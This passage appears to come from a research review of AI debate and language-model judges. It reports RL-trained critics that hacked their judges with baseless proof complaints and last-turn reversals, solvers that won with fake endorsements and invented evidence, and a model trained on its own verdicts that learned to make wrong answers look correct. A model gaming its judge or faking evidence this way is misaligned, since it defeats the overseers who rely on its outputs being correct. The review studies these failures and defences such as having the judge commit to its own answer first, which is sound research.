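*RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic that defeated the judge more thoroughly. The solver and critic were both Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The critic learned to attack every solution to the contest problems, with complaints such as "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof". The problems asked only for an answer, so a right answer was still right if the solution skipped a step. In the longer version of the debate, the critic also learned to agree with the solver at first and then denounce the solution in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

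The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy kept rising. Better solutions were presumably still a little less likely to lose, which is enough for training to favor them. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, also came to reject more of the correct solutions, but more slowly. These results come from a single training run per setup.

The two studies probably differ for several reasons. Kenton and colleagues point out that the solver in the other study had nearly mastered its problems, so the researchers had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning. The judges and the order of turns also differed. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their debate, which gave the critic the last word and no reason to be honest. They suggest penalizing a critic when the solver can show that its objection is baseless, or having both sides make their final statements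 at the same time.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, untrained critics did no better than no critic. Wells and colleagues mention unpublished work in which an untrained critic may have beaten a trained one. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. That ability may not be enough, though. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to label solutions quite well when trained with the answer key, but it improved slowly when rewarded instead for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too erratic for the critic to learn from.

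### Word limits and a rule about theorems

Kenton and colleagues got their main result only after limiting the critic's visible text. Without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer critiques. In a blog post about the work, they report that the solver's accuracy also collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, enforced by a penalty, prevented the collapse. At 150 words, the critic was already more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game.

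A word limit controls length but not jargon. It may even favor jargon, since an unfamiliar term takes up one word of the critic's limit, while explaining why the term is irrelevant can take a whole sentence. Kenton and colleagues also worry that the limit keeps the critic from properly explaining a subtle error.

The researchers are less troubled by the critic's bluffs, because developers would keep only the solver's first answer from the debate. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues the case regardless of the truth. But one model plays both the solver and the critic, so the model developers would release has also practiced bluffing. The experiments did not test whether it bluffs in other settings.

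The judge's instructions included a rule to stop the solver from using citations in place of proof. The solver could use facts from an ordinary undergraduate mathematics degree without proving them. If it relied on an advanced theorem, a paper or a known contest solution without proving the result in full, the judge had to mark the solution incorrect. The instructions warned that the solver might cite results that do not exist.

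This rule removes the benefit of citing an impressive theorem, real or invented, that the judge can't check. But under it, a solver that reaches the right answer through a genuine advanced theorem should also lose. The judge decides what counts as advanced, so the rule depends on the knowledge of the judge it is meant to protect. Every version of the training included the rule, so its effect is unknown. An instruction in the same list to ignore persuasive language did not stop the solver from winning votes with a confident tone and fake endorsements.

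### Wrong answers that look ordinary

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 4B answer grade-school word problems and grade its own answers without an answer key, then trained it to prefer answers like those it had accepted. The model had to answer in a fixed format without thinking first, which kept its accuracy near 20% and left plenty of mistakes to study. Two rounds of training raised the share of answers it accepted from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

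The judge's reward was the cause, not the training method. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward and kept everything else the same, the judge did not become more lenient and accuracy rose slightly.

The new mistakes also fooled judges that the model had never trained against. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
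| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Qwen3 4B accepted about 96% of right answers before and after training but accepted more wrong ones, so its d′ fell from roughly 1.4 to 0.5. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, ready-made explanations had mainly lowered judges' acceptance thresholds. Training against the judge also made wrong answers look almost as good as right ones. Basing the reward on the unanimous panel didn't help. The model learned to satisfy all three judges, and Qwen3 14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

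How far a judge's approval can exceed the truth depends on how often the model is wrong. If a is the model's accuracy, F the false acceptance rate and M the share of right answers that the judge rejects, then

approval − accuracy = (1 − a)F − aM ≤ 1 − a

The gap reached 0.74, out of a maximum possible 0.80 with accuracy at 0.20. When the same model could reason in writing and got 84% of similar problems right, the gap was only 0.09. Models working at the edge of their ability are therefore the most exposed, and they are the ones people most need help to supervise.

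The incorrect solutions that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before. They were neatly structured but contained wrong arithmetic. This is evidence against technical dressing, which would normally make solutions longer, although the required format left little room for it. The model seems to have learned to write incorrect solutions that read like ordinary correct ones. In contrast, when Gemma 3 12B trained against its own judgments, its approval rose in three of five runs, and its answers became longer in those runs. The share cut off by the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%. Length alone doesn't show whether these answers contained technical dressing.

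### Committing to an answer first

The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, and to accept only if the two matched. Its false acceptance rate fell to 1.2%, even though it could still see the model's solution. Hiding the solution worked about equally well, with the judge accepting about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

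Polished reasoning can't persuade a judge that uses only the final answer. If the judge also works out its own answer independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't be higher than the rate at which it gets such problems wrong, which was about 7% here. A judge that accepts 71.9% of wrong answers must be taking its "own" answer from the solution it is grading, even if its output describes a recomputation.

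Some of the improvement may have come from letting the judge reason at greater length. Qwen3 4B was right about 20% of the time when it had to answer without reasoning, but the answers it committed to as a judge were right 97% of the time, so it must have been working the problems out. The usual scoring judge could write at most 256 tokens. The judges in the experiment by Cai and colleagues had even less space to write, and they gained little from an instruction to solve the problem first.

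The rule prevented reward hacking when used as a training reward. When the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But the model's accuracy hardly changed, so a reward that can't be fooled does not by itself teach the model more mathematics.

The remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. Zhou tested this by selecting one program that the judge accepted from 16 for each problem. With Qwen3 1.7B as judge, the gap between the judge's approval and the share of programs that worked was 0.59. When the judge wrote its own solution first, the gap widened to 0.64, because most of its solutions were wrong. For Qwen3 8B, the same step narrowed the gap from 0.38 to 0.23. The strict version of the rule also requires answers that can match exactly, which rules out proofs, essays and most research.

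Debate is meant for problems the judge can't solve. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments solved about two thirds of the problems. If a judge like that committed to its own answer first, it would reject every right answer to the problems it got wrong, and the solver would lose its reward on the problems where it had done better than the judge. Committing first is therefore a good defense for problems the judge can solve, but the rest need debate or some other method.

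### Which tactics count as technical dressing

Most of the tactics that models learned were not technical.

| Learned tactic | Reported by | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Remarks in the voice of the judge or critic | Kenton and colleagues | Nontechnical credibility cue |
| Authoritative tone, bold text, capitals | Kenton and colleagues | Nontechnical credibility cue |
| Invented quotations or evidence | Kenton and colleagues; Wen and colleagues | False evidence |
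| Unjustified shortcuts in a derivation | Kenton and colleagues | Pseudo-rigor |
| Neat solutions with wrong arithmetic | Zhou | Pseudo-rigor |
| Quibbles about real or complex numbers | Kenton and colleagues | Technical dressing |
| Complaints that an answer lacks a complete proof | Wells and colleagues | Technical dressing |

None of the studies reports a solver that learned to add superfluous lemmas, equations or jargon, but this is only weak evidence that solvers don't do it. Kenton and colleagues read samples of the transcripts, partly with automated help, and give a frequency only for the impersonation. Unnecessary equations are also hard to notice in a mathematical solution, where equations are expected. The rule about theorems discouraged one obvious kind of padding, and once fake endorsements were winning most of the votes, the solver had little to gain from another trick.

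The critics did start using technical dressing without being prompted to, and they used it to argue against right answers. Rejecting right answers is usually the less harmful kind of error in training. The harm is no longer minor when the critic wins almost every time, because the solver then earns nearly the same reward for good and bad work and has little to learn from.

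## People and language models judging the same material

Kenton et al. and Wells et al. trained their critics against language-model judges, so their results don't show whether people would have resisted the same quibbles. To find out, researchers have to give people and models the same material to judge. Several groups have done this, but they compared formatting, the speaker's title or accuracy after a debate. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied jargon, equations or citations for both people and models. The six models in the detective debates read the same texts as the human judges, but they had also helped select those texts. The studies of pseudo-profound sentences compared models with ratings that people had given years earlier.

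### References and formatting

Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, found that fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and language models. The models they tested are now outdated. A fake reference is also false evidence rather than technical decoration, and formatting isn't technical.

Earlier work found that ordinary language-model judges trusted citations, but newer models seem to distrust them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) attached an invented book, web address or quotation to one of two answers to each of 150 questions. Its judges were all models, including eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The median decision model picked the better answer 66% of the time when neither answer had a citation, 81% when the worse answer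 had one and 41% when the better answer did. These models evidently counted the citation against whichever answer had it. A citation on the better answer had a similar effect on ordinary language-model judges from 2026.

Part of this distrust is justified, because the citations were invented and some were implausible. Lukassen and colleagues note that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges are too suspicious. As in the detective debates, most of the effect is not visible in average accuracy. If the citation were equally likely to be attached to either answer, accuracy would fall only from 66% to 61%.

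People may still reward heavy use of references, unlike the newest models. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that human evaluators, over three rounds of grading answers from language models, took dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. This finding is observational, not experimental. If it holds more widely, a debater who pads a weak case with references would gain votes from people and lose them with the newest models.

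*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) directly compared people and language models on formatting, using 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one written in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and bold text. Two people, Soumik and a volunteer, chose the answer they would prefer to read and use, and five language models judged the same pairs. The last column is what remains after the other two.

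| Judge | Chose formatted | Chose plain | Declared a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 63% | 37% | 0% |
| Person B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 7% |

The two people preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, but they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so formatting had no consistent effect on them. Four of the five models chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. With so few verdicts, the human figure is uncertain by about 13 points either way, which is too little to explain the results for Gemini. Llama's 73% understates its preference for formatting, because it picked the plain answer only once and called the remaining pairs ties. With its ties excluded, GPT-4o preferred formatting at the same rate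 as the people.

On a larger set of pairs that only the models judged, they preferred formatted answers most strongly for technical content. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the formatted answer every time for mathematics but showed no preference in creative writing. Some of this preference could be reasonable, since headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to use. Thirty pairs are too few to show whether people share the preference. Formatting has an advantage over equations as a test, because people and models can notice it without knowing the subject.

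Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, looked for such differences in ordinary use. They took 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers, and had six language models judge the same answers. In simplified form, their statistical model is

M = bH + gX

H is people's judgment of an answer's quality, M is the model's judgment, and X is a feature such as the amount of bold text. The factor b allows the model to use a wider or narrower range than people do, and g measures how much more the model favors the feature than people do. For bold text, g was positive for all six models. For length, g was negative, so people favored longer answers more than the models did. This is consistent with Soumik's finding that Gemini and Llama prefer padded answers, because a model can favor longer answers less strongly than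 people do.

On technical questions, the differences between people and models were not statistically significant, but there were fewer such questions, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed. The method also uses people's choices as the standard, so if jargon swayed people and models equally, g would be zero and the problem would not show up. No one changed the answers to isolate the effect of bold text, which may occur alongside other features that models favor.

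### Impressive wording and the speaker's title

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) comes closest to testing technical wording. It draws on an earlier study in which people in 24 countries rated the credibility of obscure statements, such as "It is in refining that we are guided," attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. Guan sampled 301 of these participants and gave six models the same statements with the same attributions. On a seven-point scale, people rated the scientist's statements 4.34 and the guru's 3.69. None of the models favored the scientist, whether it answered as itself or in the role of a participant, and most favored the guru.

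Guan then wrote equally meaningless statements in the vocabulary of physics. These raised the scientist's rating in ten of twelve tests, but by at most 0.89 points, and lowered the guru's rating in all twelve, by between 0.40 and 4.60 points. Physics vocabulary therefore made nonsense slightly more credible to the models, and only when it suited the speaker. It's unclear which pattern would hold for an AI debater, which has no title. The experiment is also very small, with two statements of each kind, and no people rated the physics versions, so it doesn't show how technical wording affects people.

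People and language models can disagree about which texts look trustworthy even when no one has altered the texts to test a particular cue. *Beyond Belief* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.22 between a language-model judge's trust scores for 180 texts and the ratings of two people. The two people's ratings had a correlation of only 0.44 with each other, but that explains only part of the mismatch. By the standard formula for averaging raters, a judge that perfectly captured what the two people had in common would still have reached a correlation of about 0.78 with their average rating. A developer can't assume that wording a model scores as untrustworthy will also seem untrustworthy to people.

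### Accuracy before and after a debate

The study by Carro and colleagues is the best comparison so far of people and models as debate judges. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known scientific or technological subject, and another argued for a false one. The judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. The five experiments included 507 people, but the table's figures for people come from only one experiment, in which they judged debates alone. Those percentages are consistent with a group of 92, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterward.

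| Judge | Right before | Right after | Change in points | Change in number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 | −28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | +5.6 | −37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 | −43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 | +6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | −1.5 | +11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | −6.3 | +43% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 | +90% |

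The last column is calculated from the accuracies. Among the models, only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance (p = .068).

People gained about three times as many percentage points as GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 eliminated a larger share of its errors. Both measures are valid, and they differ because a judge who is right 85% of the time has only 15 points left to gain, while people had almost 59.

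The same confusion can look like a benefit or a harm, depending on the judges' starting accuracy. If a debate only confused its readers into guessing, accuracy would rise to 50% for people who started at 41.3% and fall to 50% for models that started at 85%. Guessing could account for about half of the people's gain, and their 53 correct answers out of 92 are not clearly better than guessing.

People started below 50% partly because Carro and colleagues made sure that about half of them held a wrong general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. The models' training data probably included the relevant facts. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, so debates on these subjects had less new information to give a model.

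The researchers also tried to give the models a similar starting point by instructing them to hold either the right or the wrong general belief. This lowered their starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. After the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 changed by less than two points. But the judges still differ even when their starting accuracy matches, because a model told to believe that supersonic airliners never flew may still have the correct information, unlike a person who really believes it. The models were also told to change their view if the debate gave them strong reasons, so the results partly measure how they balance two instructions.

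People also had an advantage when they judged in groups. Combining their votes, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. No such method gave the models a significant gain. Panels of copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and using different models may not solve this. Lukassen and colleagues found that decision models and ordinary language models changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts (a correlation of 0.95). Groups of people may therefore resist a misleading cue better than panels of models, even if individual people and models are equally easy to sway, though nobody has tested this with jargon.

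### Checking the critic or taking its word

Elasky and colleagues offer a possible reason why some judges gain from debate and others don't, although they tested only models. A strong model wrote a solution, a second copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or object, and a weaker model judged the solution. The researchers compared this with consultancy and examined whether judges that reached a correct verdict had worked anything out for themselves. The table gives the gain in macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights right and wrong solutions equally.

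| Judge | Gain from debate, in points | Checked for itself, consultancy | Checked for itself, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The judges that gained from debate checked the critic's objections. In one kind of logic puzzle, for example, the critic could point to a grid that contradicted the solver's rule, and the judge could look at the grid. The two judges that gained nothing mostly summarized the objections as if they were testimony. With a critic, gpt-oss 20B checked less than it did without one.

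A judge who relies on testimony has little evidence except how competent each speaker sounds, so jargon should affect that judge more than one who checks the solutions. This is an inference, because Elasky and colleagues did not vary the wording. Their explanation also rests on five pairs of models. In the two pairs where debate brought no gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so debate might have failed even if those judges had checked everything.

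Later results weaken the distinction. In the June 2026 version of their post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that Qwen3.5 35B, as a judge, had a recall (roughly, the share of solutions it classified correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. For gpt-oss 20B, the figures were 0.90 and 0.56. They conclude that the judges are probably often "just rubber stamping" the critic's view. Problems that defeat the critic are harder, which must explain some of the drop. But the checking rates in the table come only from correct verdicts, so a judge could look careful there and still accept bad objections elsewhere.

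Nobody has recorded how often human debate judges check this way themselves. On a technical subject, many couldn't and would have to take a debater's word. Models can be misled too. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B lost considerable accuracy as judges when a lone adviser defended the wrong answer, and their accuracy was steadier when they read a debate.

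### What a fair comparison needs

To be compared, people and models would have to judge the same items, and each item should come in a plain version and a version that adds jargon, equations or pseudo-rigor without changing the content. Both right and wrong answers need these additions, to show whether judges become more willing to accept any answer or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. People and models should also be asked the same question and given the same possible replies. In Soumik's study, the two people said which answer they would rather read and use, whereas the models gave a general verdict and could declare a tie.

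Comparing people and models by their verdicts is safer than comparing them by their ratings. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) found that people could say how convincing a single paragraph was but models of the time could not, so the researchers looked at the answers the models gave after reading the evidence. Newer models can give ratings, but they use the scale differently from people. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) reports that models scored debate speeches lower than people did overall and drew sharper distinctions between strong and weak ones. If a model spreads its scores twice as widely as people do, a cue with the same effect on both will appear to affect the model twice as much.

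Even with identical questions, a difference in baseline can produce a false contrast between judges. In the following invented example, a layperson and a strong model judge the same answers, and technical dressing lowers both acceptance thresholds (c) by 0.4 without changing discriminability (d′).

| Judge | Answers | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
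| Layperson | Plain | 40% | 60% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Layperson | Dressed | 56% | 74% | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Model | Plain | 11% | 89% | 2.5 | 0 |
| Model | Dressed | 20% | 95% | 2.5 | −0.4 |

Jargon changed the layperson and the model by the same amount, measured in c and d′, but comparing their false acceptance rates can make either look easier to sway. The layperson's rate rises by more points (16, against 9 for the model), while the model's rises by a larger proportion, nearly doubling while the layperson's grows by less than half. In a debate where only the wrong side used jargon, the right side's share of wins would fall from 64% to 53% with the layperson and from 96% to 93% with the model. Those percentages are useful to a developer estimating how many wrong verdicts to expect. The changes in c and d′ are the better measure of whether people or models are more susceptible to jargon.

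Common summary scores mix these two quantities. A reader commenting on the post by Elasky and colleagues objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges who accept and reject about equally often. If half of all solutions are right, a judge who accepts a random half of them scores 0.50, and one who accepts a random 90% scores about 0.40, though neither can tell right from wrong. Elasky and colleagues responded by recalculating their results with Youden's J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, which is zero for any judge who guesses. The gains from debate remained. But J still depends on the threshold when a judge does better than guessing. For the hypothetical judge in the first section, dressing that only lowered the threshold would reduce J from 0.50 to 0.43 and leave d′ almost unchanged.

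Repeating a prompt adds little information to such a study. When Guan's models answered as themselves, the 301 trials for each set of statements used only four distinct prompts, and some models gave the same rating every time a prompt was repeated. A hundred people can disagree about one item, so a study of people benefits from more judges as well as more items, while a study of a model depends almost entirely on having many different items.

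Researchers could model a study on the detective debates by Liu and colleagues if they used many more stories and did not have a language model help select the debates. To measure c and d′, they would also need to show some judges one answer at a time and ask whether it is right.
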